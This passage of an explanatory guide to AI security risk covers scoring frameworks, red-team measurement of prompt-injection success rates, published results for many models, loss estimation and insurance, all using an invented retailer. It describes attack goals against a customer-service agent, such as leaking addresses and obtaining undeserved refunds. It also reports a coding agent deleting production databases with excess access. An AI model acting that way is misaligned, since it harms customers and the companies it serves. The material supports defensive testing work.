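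Shapira and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a company with several models could score each one separately and merge the results into one list ordered by severity. With the present formula, such a list could lead staff to protect a model that outsiders can barely reach. If a company wants one list, it should use the plain feasibilities, the same set of attacks and the same definitions of severity for every model. The systems' owners should also agree on what counts as "very high" harm, since a catalogue manager and a privacy officer may use the term differently.

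Scores for the same system are also hard to compare over time. If the researchers add an attack that turns out to be the hardest on the list, or change *ε*, the scores of the other attacks can change even though the system hasn't. A company that reports its scores to the board every quarter should therefore recalculate the old ones before announcing any improvement.

AIVSS scores are somewhat easier to compare between agents because their formula does not depend on what else is on the list. But they still depend on someone's judgement of ten factors and of the defences. Rating defences as "strong" rather than "partial" lowers a score by almost a fifth, so a team that rates its own defences generously can make its agent look safer than a more cautious team's.

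### Success rates from research papers

FRAME takes its success rates from papers published since 2010 at selected conferences and in selected journals. ChatGPT extracts the results. The researchers checked 50 records by hand, gave them an average accuracy of 0.8, and present this as confirmation that the process works. But an accuracy of 0.8 also means that a noticeable share of the information is wrong, and an error in a success rate directly affects the final score.

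The papers are also a poor match for many businesses. Computer vision accounts for 56% of them and cybersecurity for 21%. More than 80% of the recorded attacks aim to make a model give wrong answers, and only 4% aim to make it unavailable. FRAME may find few close matches for the retailer's refund-claim classifier and fall back on very different systems.

The repeated scores in the trial suggest that something like this happened. The email filter, picture ranker, review scorer and product search handle quite different data. Yet if evasion was the easiest attack on all four, and the owners rated the harm as the scores imply, FRAME used a success rate of 74.8% for each. This could be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that all four estimates came from the same broad group of papers.

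Even a closely matching result comes from laboratory conditions. Researchers choose the model and decide how many queries the attacker gets, and they are more likely to publish an attack that works. Many also assume access that outsiders rarely have. FRAME's questions about access correct for part of this, but they can't show whether an attack that worked on a test dataset would get past the retailer's fraud team.

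If attackers evade the classifier in 20% of attempts instead of 70%, the score for evasion in the earlier example falls from 2.8 to 0.8. The retailer can get a better estimate of the success rate by attacking its own classifier than by using the published figure.

FRAME's largest omission is prompt injection, which is not among its 78 attacks. "LLM" is one of the answers to the question about the model's task, so a company could fill in the questionnaire for a customer service agent and receive a ranking that leaves out the most obvious threat to it. Somebody without expertise, the kind of user FRAME is meant for, might not notice.

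### When a rough grid is enough

A grid will serve the retailer about as well as either scoring system. The retailer has four main threats to rank, and its staff can discuss all of them in one meeting. They can also rank attacks on the classifier, attacks on the agent and ordinary fraud in the same grid. The fraud team may know how often customers try to cheat, an important factor that neither FRAME nor AIVSS includes.

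A rough method is also enough when the decision would be the same for any reasonable score. If anyone can email an agent that has access to every customer's order, the retailer should restrict that access whether the threat scores 6.3 or 7.6.

The retailer can test its grid by changing each rating by one level and checking whether the top threats stay at the top. If they do, more precise numbers would add little. If a change moves a threat out of the top group, the retailer should find out more about that rating. It should also discuss any threat with the highest impact separately, without multiplying its ratings, so that an unlikely threat such as a leaked address gets attention despite its low score.

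FRAME is more useful when a company has many models of the older kind and nobody who knows the attacks. Its questionnaire and list of attacks can reveal a threat that a meeting would miss, and its rules for excluding impossible attacks save time. The company could use these parts and ignore the decimals in the scores. AIVSS makes the most sense for a large company whose security team already handles hundreds of flaws by CVSS score and needs to add its agents' flaws to the same queue.

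In either case, the person who presents the ranking should be able to explain, without mentioning the score, why the first threat ranks above the second. This is easy for the review-scoring system, because anyone can post a review and see the result. If the only explanation is that one threat scored 6.41 and the other 6.35, as with two attacks on the satellite, the company should treat them as equal.

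## Testing how often an attack succeeds

The retailer needs more than a ranking based on judgement or published papers to find out whether an attack would work on its own systems. It can use red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Setting up a test

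The retailer first has to choose a specific goal for the attacker, such as getting the service agent to send another customer's delivery address to an outsider. A goal like "check whether the service agent is secure" is too vague for anyone to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The testers should have the same access as a real attacker, so they can send email and put text in an order's delivery notes, but can't read the agent's instructions. Giving them more access may help them find weaknesses faster, but the success rate would describe an attacker with that extra access.

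An attack should count as successful only if it causes a harmful outcome that somebody can verify, such as a fictional customer's address arriving in the tester's mailbox. Counting every strange reply would overstate the success rate. Testers who read only the replies could miss successful attacks, because an agent can reply normally while sending data elsewhere.

Each of an attacker's goals needs its own success rate, because a company that sees only the average can't tell which goals to worry about. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes testing five goals against an agent. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but attempts to make the agent run a malicious program often succeeded, while the file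 theft seldom did.

The test should cover the whole system, including its filters, tools and refund limit. The retailer can test a copy of the system with invented customers so that no real addresses leak. The retailer should also send the copy ordinary emails, because an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect security score but be useless.

The retailer needs a baseline error rate for its return-fraud classifier. In an invented example, the classifier approves 10% of a set of fraudulent claims as first written and 25% after testers reword them. Rewording accounts for 15 percentage points of the 25%, and the other 10 are ordinary error. The retailer must also remove the test claims from its data before the monthly retraining, or it could poison its own model.

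These results can quickly become outdated. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, and its *Announcements* page lists two more new models on 9 November. A retailer that tests its agent once a year could easily be relying on results for a model it no longer uses. It should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

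An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate for attacks on one of its own models by an attacker who adapts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that figure as still a meaningful risk. The retailer could lower the risk by limiting how many emails the agent will answer from one customer, though an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

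A test with no successes does not show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, called the 95% bound, is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is roughly

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is no more than 5%, the retailer would need nearly 6,000 attempts without a success.

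The attempts also have to differ from each other. Sending the same email 300 times shows how consistently the agent handles that email but shows very little about how it handles other wordings. If the testers write 30 emails and send each one 10 times, the cautious choice is to set *n* to 30, which gives a bound of 10%.

Small differences between tests may be due to chance. Three successes in 300 attempts give a measured rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If six of 300 attempts succeed after an update, the retailer can't conclude that the update made the agent less secure.

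### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Suppose each of an attacker's first 20 attempts has a 1% chance of success. The attacker then works out what the agent responds to, and each of the next 10 attempts has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one success over all 30 attempts is about 91%. If the rate had stayed at 1%, it would have been about 26%.

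The formula can also overstate the risk when *p* is an average over several goals or scenarios. If half the scenarios have a success rate of 2% and the other half are impossible, the average is 1%. The formula gives 63% for 100 attempts, but the attacker would succeed in only about 43% of scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the impossible ones.

Published results show this second effect clearly. The table compares the formula with measurements from CAISI, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model.)

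| Model tested | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

An extreme case is a test in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. The attacker got 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. Because all the successes came from one scenario, the average does not represent any of the scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that one and zero in the other 13.

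If it can, the retailer should let testers make a long series of attempts at each goal, learning as they go, and record whether and when they first succeed. This is better than calculating the effect of 100 attempts from a single-attempt rate, because learning raises the risk and averaging can overstate it.

### Recent results for prompt injection

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 has some of the most detailed published figures, all on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic ran the tests on its own model, but many of the attacks came from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The figures below are for the model with "extended thinking" turned on, which lets it reason at length before acting.

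| Task | Source of the attacks | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded, safeguards off | Attacker succeeded, safeguards on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed agent tasks | 1,130 attacks selected from a public contest | 15 | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Coding | Gray Swan's automated tool | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | Gray Swan's automated tool | 200 per scenario | 1 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |
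| Browsing the web | Professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios | 0 of 129 |

The zero result for browsing attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called it a big deal, given that OpenAI had said in December that the problem might never be fully solved. But with safeguards on, attackers had already got past the previous version, Claude Opus 4.8, in only 1 of the 129 scenarios. The model itself did improve, since with safeguards off the number fell from 81 scenarios to 11. Attacks on Opus 5 with safeguards on may still succeed. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate. Attempts at the same scenario are probably related, and counting scenarios instead gives a bound of 2.3%.

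Many companies should also look at the results with safeguards off. The safeguards in Anthropic's own products include software that checks incoming material for injected instructions and, in some products, software that blocks dangerous actions. A retailer that builds its own agent on a rented model may not have these safeguards, so it should ask the supplier which ones are included.

Success rates can differ greatly between models. In the browsing test with safeguards off, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. The rates were much closer in coding, at 0.31% and 0.45%. A model that resists injection in one kind of work may not resist it in another. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its September model resists injection better than Opus 5.

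Anthropic also tested competitors' models on the mixed agent tasks. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without added safeguards, while the competitors' public services may have had some, which would have favoured the competitors.

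In December 2026, Gray Swan, an outside tester, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, though it also works with several of the developers it rates.

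### Comparing results from different tests

OpenAI and Anthropic reported different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, but both can be right because they measured different attacks. OpenAI called Sol its most robust model yet against prompt injection and reported a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct injection. Anthropic tested indirect injection and found hardly any change, with attackers succeeding 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a secondhand account of OpenAI's figures for a newer model, also gives different figures for the two kinds of attack, with 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect.

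Comparing one developer's models over time is also difficult, because a higher success rate may mean that the model became less secure or that the attacks improved. VentureBeat reported that 200 injection attempts in a coding environment all failed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. In the July system card, attackers succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against the newer Opus 4.8.

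*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer. A buyer comparing two suppliers should ask whether they used the same attacks, allowed the same number of attempts and counted the same outcomes as successes. If they didn't, the buyer can run the same small test on both products, which would probably be more useful than either supplier's figure.

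### Attackers who adapt

A company can conveniently rerun a fixed set of attacks after every update, but the results become less informative as models improve. Anthropic has stopped reporting one such test because its models were already at or near the best possible score. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that attackers who adapted could get past 12 defences. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

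CAISI saw a similar change when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Its testers raised the success rate from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest attack they developed for that model. The model is old, but the increase shows how much a result can depend on the effort behind the attack.

The measured success rates against Opus 5 in coding may therefore be too low. Gray Swan's tool had practised on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic points out that the test favoured the attacker in other ways, since real attackers usually don't know the exact setting they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. Not knowing the setting may offer limited protection, though, because CAISI's new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

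### Who should do the testing

Automated tools are the cheapest way to make thousands of attempts, and a company can run these tools overnight after each update. They work best for known attacks and variations on them. More capable tools can adapt, but they are expensive to develop. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. A small company would have to rent such a tool or use a simpler one.

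Using an internal team takes staff time, but the team has knowledge that isn't built into a general tool. The retailer's fraud team knows which excuses customers use and how refunds work, and its IT staff know that the agent reads delivery notes. Two people could probably write and try a few hundred attacks in a week. However, they may share the assumptions of the people who built the system, such as that order records are safe.

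Outside testers are more likely to question those assumptions. Nasr and colleagues consider people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but note that testing with many people is expensive. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the new contest offers $300,000 in prizes for breaking models from leading AI companies. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts in an earlier Gray Swan contest and found at least one successful attack against each of 13 models. If the new contest attracts as many attempts, the prizes will cost about $1.20 per attempt, not counting the cost of running the contest.

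The retailer can test its agent without running a contest. Its own staff could start with attacks that try to cause the two worst outcomes, a leaked address and an undeserved refund. They could save every attack they try, including the failures, and have a simple program repeat them after each update. It would make sense to hire an outside tester for a few days before giving the agent more power, such as a higher refund limit. Any tester needs time to adapt after the first attempts fail, or the retailer will mostly learn how its agent handles familiar attacks.

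### What a success rate leaves out

However many attempts a test includes, its result applies only to the kinds of attack it tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. Another researcher then tried a different approach and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. The first result could have been accurate for the attacks the firm tested, but the bound did not apply to the new approach.

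Testers may also choose the wrong goal. The retailer might spend a week trying to extract addresses when real attackers want free replacements for goods they claim never arrived. Talking to the fraud team before the test would reduce this risk, although criminals may still try something the team hasn't seen.

Testing also doesn't show how many people will attack. To get a first idea, the retailer can search the agent's inbox and order notes for text that gives instructions to software rather than asking a person for help. The search will miss well-disguised attacks, so the count is only a minimum, but it comes from the retailer's own customers and is easy to get.

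## Estimating losses and choosing what to fix first

The retailer now has success rates from its tests and a rough count of the hostile messages in its agent's inbox. To decide what to fix first, it also has to estimate the cost of a successful attack. The usual way to combine these figures is to calculate the expected annual loss, which is the number of harmful events per year multiplied by their average cost. The result is an amount of money, so managers can compare it with the price of a fix.

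### How FAIR breaks down a loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating such losses. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes it as the most common way for banks to put numbers on cyber threats. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes the method as two standards. One of them, the *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard* (2021), defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss.

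To estimate frequency, FAIR separates attempts ("threat events") from successes ("loss events"):

loss events per year = threat events per year × chance that each one succeeds

Every email that tries to trick the service agent is a threat event, but only the ones that work are loss events. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard* (2021) recommends estimating the number of loss events directly when a company has good enough records of past losses, and otherwise estimating the number of attempts and their chance of success separately. The retailer has no such records, but it can count the attempts in its inbox and estimate the chance of success from its tests.

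If a company has no test results, an analyst using FAIR can instead rank attackers by skill and estimate what share of them the defences can resist. This seems a poor fit for language models, because a beginner who copies a working attack message from a forum can do as well as the expert who wrote it.

The Open Group also advises against combining different kinds of harm in one estimate, so the retailer should analyse stolen refunds and leaked records separately, even though both would result from attacks on the same agent.

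### Which losses to count

The table lists the main losses from an attack on an AI system and the FAIR category that fits each best.

| Loss | What the retailer would count | FAIR category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | Refunds that nobody was owed | Replacement |
| Data exposure | Investigating the leak, telling customers, paying for credit monitoring | Response |
| Downtime | Staff answering email by hand; sales lost for good | Productivity |
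| Wrong decisions | Unsold stock; honest customers who leave after a refusal | None of its own; often productivity or reputation |
| Regulatory cost | Fines and settlements | Fines and judgments |
| Lost trade secrets | Sales lost to a rival that copied a model or a pricing method | Competitive advantage |

Loss estimates can easily be too high. If the website goes down for an hour, some customers will come back the next day, so those sales are delayed rather than lost. A customer who leaves after a leak should be counted under data exposure or reputation, but not both. Estimates can also easily leave out costs, such as the engineering work needed to remove a compromised model and connect a new one, which FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* includes.

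Some losses occur only if other people react. In FAIR these are "secondary" losses, and the analyst multiplies each by the chance that it happens. Suppose a leak of the retailer's order records would cost $300,000 for investigators and lawyers, $400,000 to contact and support 100,000 customers, and $300,000 in lost business. There is also a 50% chance of $1 million in fines and settlements, which adds $500,000. The average cost of a leak is then $1.5 million. (These numbers, like the rest of the retailer's, are invented.)

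FAIR counts only losses to the company. If a violent former partner gets a customer's address from the agent, FAIR counts what the company loses through any lawsuit, fine or bad publicity, but not the harm to the customer. This is another reason to discuss that threat separately.

### The service agent in dollars

Suppose the agent receives 2,000 hostile messages a year that try to get a refund. If 1% succeed and each takes the maximum of $200, the expected annual loss is

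2,000 × 0.01 × $200 = $4,000

A large leak would happen at most once in a year, so the retailer uses a probability instead of a count. If the chance is 2% a year, the expected annual loss is

0.02 × $1,500,000 = $30,000

The retailer is considering two controls. The first removes the agent's bulk access to records, so that it can open only the orders of the customer who wrote in. This costs $10,000 a year, including extra work for staff, and cuts the chance of a large leak to a tenth. The second is a filter that looks for injected instructions. It costs $25,000 a year and halves both losses.

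| | No change | Remove bulk access | Filter | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen refunds | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Leaked records | $30,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Cost of controls | $0 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Total per year | $34,000 | $17,000 | $42,000 | $38,500 |

Removing bulk access costs $10,000 and prevents $27,000 of expected loss, so the retailer should do it first. The filter costs $25,000 and would prevent $17,000 on its own. Once the retailer has removed bulk access, the filter prevents only $3,500 because most of the loss it would have prevented is already gone. Adding up what two controls would each save on their own can therefore overstate what they save together.

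The likelihood-impact grid ranked stolen refunds above leaked details, but in money the leak is more than seven times as large.

### Using ranges when data are thin

The 2% is the least reliable number in the calculation because nobody knows how often such leaks happen. The Open Group recommends giving a range instead, wide enough that the analyst is 90% sure it contains the true value.

People tend to make these ranges too narrow, and the standard describes a way to check. The analyst imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. One wins if the true value falls within the range, and the other wins if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

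Suppose the retailer is 90% sure that the yearly chance of a leak is between 0.2% and 5%, and that a leak would cost between $200,000 and $5 million. Multiplying the two low figures gives $400 a year, and multiplying the two high ones gives $250,000. This range is too wide, because the chance and the cost are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

A Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by picking a random value from each range, multiplying the two and repeating the process thousands of times. If both quantities follow a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are very large, 90% of the results fall between about $1,000 and $97,000. Half are below $10,000, but the average is about $26,000.

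The average should guide this decision because, unlike the midpoint, it reflects the size of the rare, very expensive outcomes. At the midpoint of $10,000, removing bulk access would save $9,000 a year, slightly less than it costs. On average it would save about $23,000, so a manager who looked only at the midpoint would turn down a worthwhile control.

None of this makes the inputs more reliable. In *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, chief information security officer at JP Morgan, calls modelling a bank's loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". The criticism is fair, and it applies even more to attacks on AI, which are less well recorded. A simulation can also make guesses look like measurements, particularly if a slide leaves out where the ranges came from.

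### Working backwards from the decision

The retailer can avoid part of this problem by calculating each control's break-even chance, which is how likely a leak would have to be for the control to pay for itself. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" if more precision would not change the decision. Here, the estimate only has to be precise enough to tell whether the chance of a leak is above or below break-even.

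Let *p* be the yearly chance of a large leak. Removing bulk access prevents 90% of the expected loss from leaks, so it breaks even when

0.9 × *p* × $1,500,000 = $10,000

This gives *p* ≈ 0.74%, or one leak in 135 years. The filter halves both losses, so it breaks even when

0.5 × ($4,000 + *p* × $1,500,000) = $25,000

This gives *p* ≈ 3.1%, or one leak in about 33 years. Each figure assumes that its control is the only one in place. If the retailer has already removed bulk access, the filter is worth its cost only if the chance of a leak was originally above about 31%.

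The cost of a leak is also uncertain, but the retailer can repeat the calculation with other values.

| Cost of a leak | Break-even chance, removing bulk access | Break-even chance, filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| $1.5 million | 0.74% | 3.1% |
| $5 million | 0.22% | 0.92% |

A company that doesn't know whether the true chance is 1% or 3% can still say that it is probably above 0.74%. Test results can help it make that judgment. Suppose the retailer's testers got bulk records out of the agent in 1% of attempts. One serious attempt a year would put the chance of a leak at 1%, which is enough to justify removing the access. It would take four attempts a year to justify the filter. The fraud team may not know how many attempts to expect, but "at least one a year" is much easier to judge than a probability of 0.74%.

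The method is less helpful when the break-even chance falls in the middle of the range managers consider plausible. The retailer could then run more tests specifically to narrow that range, or choose a control that is easy to reverse.

### A ceiling on spending

The Gordon-Loeb model, which two economists of information security published in 2002, deals with how much to spend in total. Let *v* be the chance of a breach without further spending, *L* the loss if it happens and *s*(*z*, *v*) the chance that remains after spending *z*. The net benefit is

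(*v* − *s*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

A company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Under the model's assumptions, the best amount *z*\* is never more than

*v* × *L* ÷ *e* ≈ 0.37 × *v* × *L*

where *e* is about 2.718. The ceiling is therefore 37% of the expected loss, which is sometimes confused with the loss from a single breach. For the retailer's leak, 37% of the expected $30,000 is about $11,000, while 37% of the full $1.5 million would be about $550,000.

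According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the rule assumes that each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending reduces it to zero. Gordon and Loeb proved the rule for two broad classes of the function *s*. Mathematicians later extended it to many others, but two other papers gave examples in which it fails.

The same article uses an invented manufacturer to show that companies should not always spend the most on protecting their most vulnerable data. To protect data worth $100 million, the company should spend $4 million if the chance of a breach is 60%, but only $3 million if it is 80%. The example assumes that spending lowers the chance of a breach faster where defences are weakest, so the company reaches the point of diminishing returns sooner.

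The rule happens to agree with the retailer's calculation. Its total expected loss is $34,000, so the ceiling is about $12,500, which is enough to remove bulk access but not to add the filter. But the model assumes that a company can buy any amount of security, while real controls often can't be bought in part. If removing bulk access cost $20,000, it would exceed the ceiling and still save $7,000 a year. The retailer should then decide by comparing cost and savings directly.

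The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) applies the model to current threats and advises companies to update the model's inputs as conditions change. It also recommends including costs that fall on customers and partners, which raises the amount of security spending that would be best for society.

### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

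A company can avoid a risk by giving up whatever creates it, reduce it, transfer part of it to someone else or accept it.

| Choice | Typical control | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid | Take away a permission the agent can do without | Staff have to do that part of the work |
| Reduce | Human approval above a limit | Delays, and approvers who stop paying attention |
| Reduce | Limits on messages or refunds per customer | May block honest customers; attackers can use several accounts |
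| Reduce | Checked sources of training data | Slower retraining and more work for staff |
| Transfer | Insurance | Exclusions and low limits |
| Accept | A written decision and money set aside | The company pays for the whole loss |

Removing permissions is usually the best place to start, because it works even against attacks nobody has thought of. It also limits accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how a coding agent at a company called PocketOS deleted the company's production databases in nine seconds in April 2026, using broader access than it needed. No attacker was involved, so a company that counts only attacks will underestimate the value of removing permissions.

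Human approval of small sums can cost as much as it saves. Suppose the retailer lowers the limit for automatic refunds from $200 to $50. Each of the 20 successful thefts would then take $50 instead of $200, which saves $3,000 a year. But if employees have to check 3,000 honest refunds at two minutes each, the 100 hours of work would cost $3,000 at $30 an hour. A thief could also still get $200 by asking for $50 four times.

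A daily cap on total refunds is cheaper and limits the loss from many attacks in a short time, which the expected loss doesn't show. A message that works once may work again, but the Open Group's standards assume that events are independent. If 500 people copied the message from a forum over a weekend, they could take $100,000, which is 25 times the expected loss for a year. A cap of $5,000 a day would limit the weekend's loss to $10,000 and would rarely affect honest customers if normal refunds stay well below it.

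Whoever approves a refund needs information that the attacker can't change. PwC advises passing an agent's work through a control the agent cannot influence whenever the outcome must be correct every time, Help Net Security reports. The retailer's employee should therefore check the order itself rather than rely on the agent's summary.

Checking data sources matters more for the return-fraud classifier. The retailer could wait 60 days before using a claim for training, so that disputes have time to arrive. Staff could also review a sample of the approved claims. The delay would make the classifier slower to learn about new kinds of fraud.

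Accepting a risk can be sensible. Once the retailer has removed bulk access and added a daily cap, about $7,000 of expected loss remains, and no control on its list would remove that loss for less than that amount. The retailer should still record that it has accepted this loss, so that nobody later assumes the problem was solved.

### What insurance covered in 2026

Insurance can pay for part of a loss, but in 2026 it became harder to tell which part. Most older policies did not mention AI. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, insurers have begun to replace this "silent" cover with exclusions, lower limits and questions for applicants.

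The clearest change was in commercial general liability insurance, which covers other people's claims for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for much of the US market, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that it may take some time to learn how many do. A company can search its renewal documents for the form numbers CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08.

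*The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, but that AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to policies covering directors and professional errors.

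The retailer's main protection against a leak would be cyber insurance. In August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that cyber insurers, by contrast, were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. In December, the law firm Stewarts reported in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that cyber policies did not yet commonly exclude attacks carried out by AI.

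That does not settle whether a policy covers prompt injection. Cyber policies typically pay for events like unauthorised access, malicious code or an attack that shuts down a system. An insurance executive told Reuters that the hard cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. The retailer's case falls in between, because it involves an attacker but the agent opens the records with its own valid access. The retailer should describe this exact scenario to its insurer and get a written answer on whether it is covered.

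A policy with an overall limit of $5 million may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to the opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. With such a policy, the retailer would have to pay $1 million of the cost of a $1.5 million leak itself. Some insurers also exclude failures that affect many customers at once, which could matter to a company that rents the same model as thousands of others. A manager at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a shared model.

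Even insurers find it hard to say which policy covers an AI loss. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that a report from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describes four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a failure at an AI provider, without specifying which policy would pay for each. In October, the head of the broker Marsh warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have a reason to oppose exclusions because they earn money by selling policies, but the uncertainty affects buyers too.

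Insurers have also begun to sell policies specifically for AI. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a Cowbell policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. It may cover misdirected payments, exposed data and runaway charges for AI services. Because the policy is so new, it has no history of paid claims, and buyers can judge it only by its wording.

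The retailer can also estimate what insurance is worth. With a 2% chance of a leak and a policy limit of $500,000, the expected payout is $10,000 a year. Removing bulk access lowers that to $1,000. Insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out, so insurance makes most sense for a loss that would threaten the company's survival. The retailer would also do better to fix the agent first and then ask for a lower premium. In comments published by the University of Maryland, Lawrence Gordon, one of the model's creators, treats buying insurance as part of the same decision as other security spending.

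### Comparing it with ordinary security

Businesses should weigh spending on attacks on AI systems against spending on every other security problem. Suppose the retailer also faces a 5% yearly chance of a ransomware attack that would cost $1 million. If a second login step for all staff costs $8,000 a year and halves that chance, it saves an average of $25,000 a year, or about $3.10 per dollar spent. Removing the agent's bulk access saves $2.70 per dollar. Both are worth doing, but a retailer with only $10,000 should choose the login step. The filter saves less than 70 cents per dollar even before the retailer makes any other change.

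Ordinary threats also appear to be growing. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Two short periods don't establish a trend, and the article doesn't give a rate per client. But Marsh says that attackers are using AI to find old weaknesses such as unpatched software, which is a reason to spend more on patching. An AI security budget that pays only for protecting models would not cover that work.

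The same comparison applies to the classifier. Suppose fraudsters file 2,000 false claims a year, worth $60 each, and reword a quarter of them to get past it. In the test, the classifier's error rate was 10% for claims as first written and 25% for reworded ones. At those rates, ordinary mistakes cost $12,000 a year and rewording adds $4,500. The retailer may therefore save more by improving the classifier's general accuracy than by defending against evasion.

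### Who decides, and when to decide again

The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to change the system, and any loss should come out of their budget. For the service agent, this is probably the head of customer service. The security team can supply the estimates, but under The Open Group's standard, analysts should not replace the company's tolerance for loss with their own. A privacy officer should also have a say, because customers would suffer much of the harm from a leak and have nobody else to represent them.

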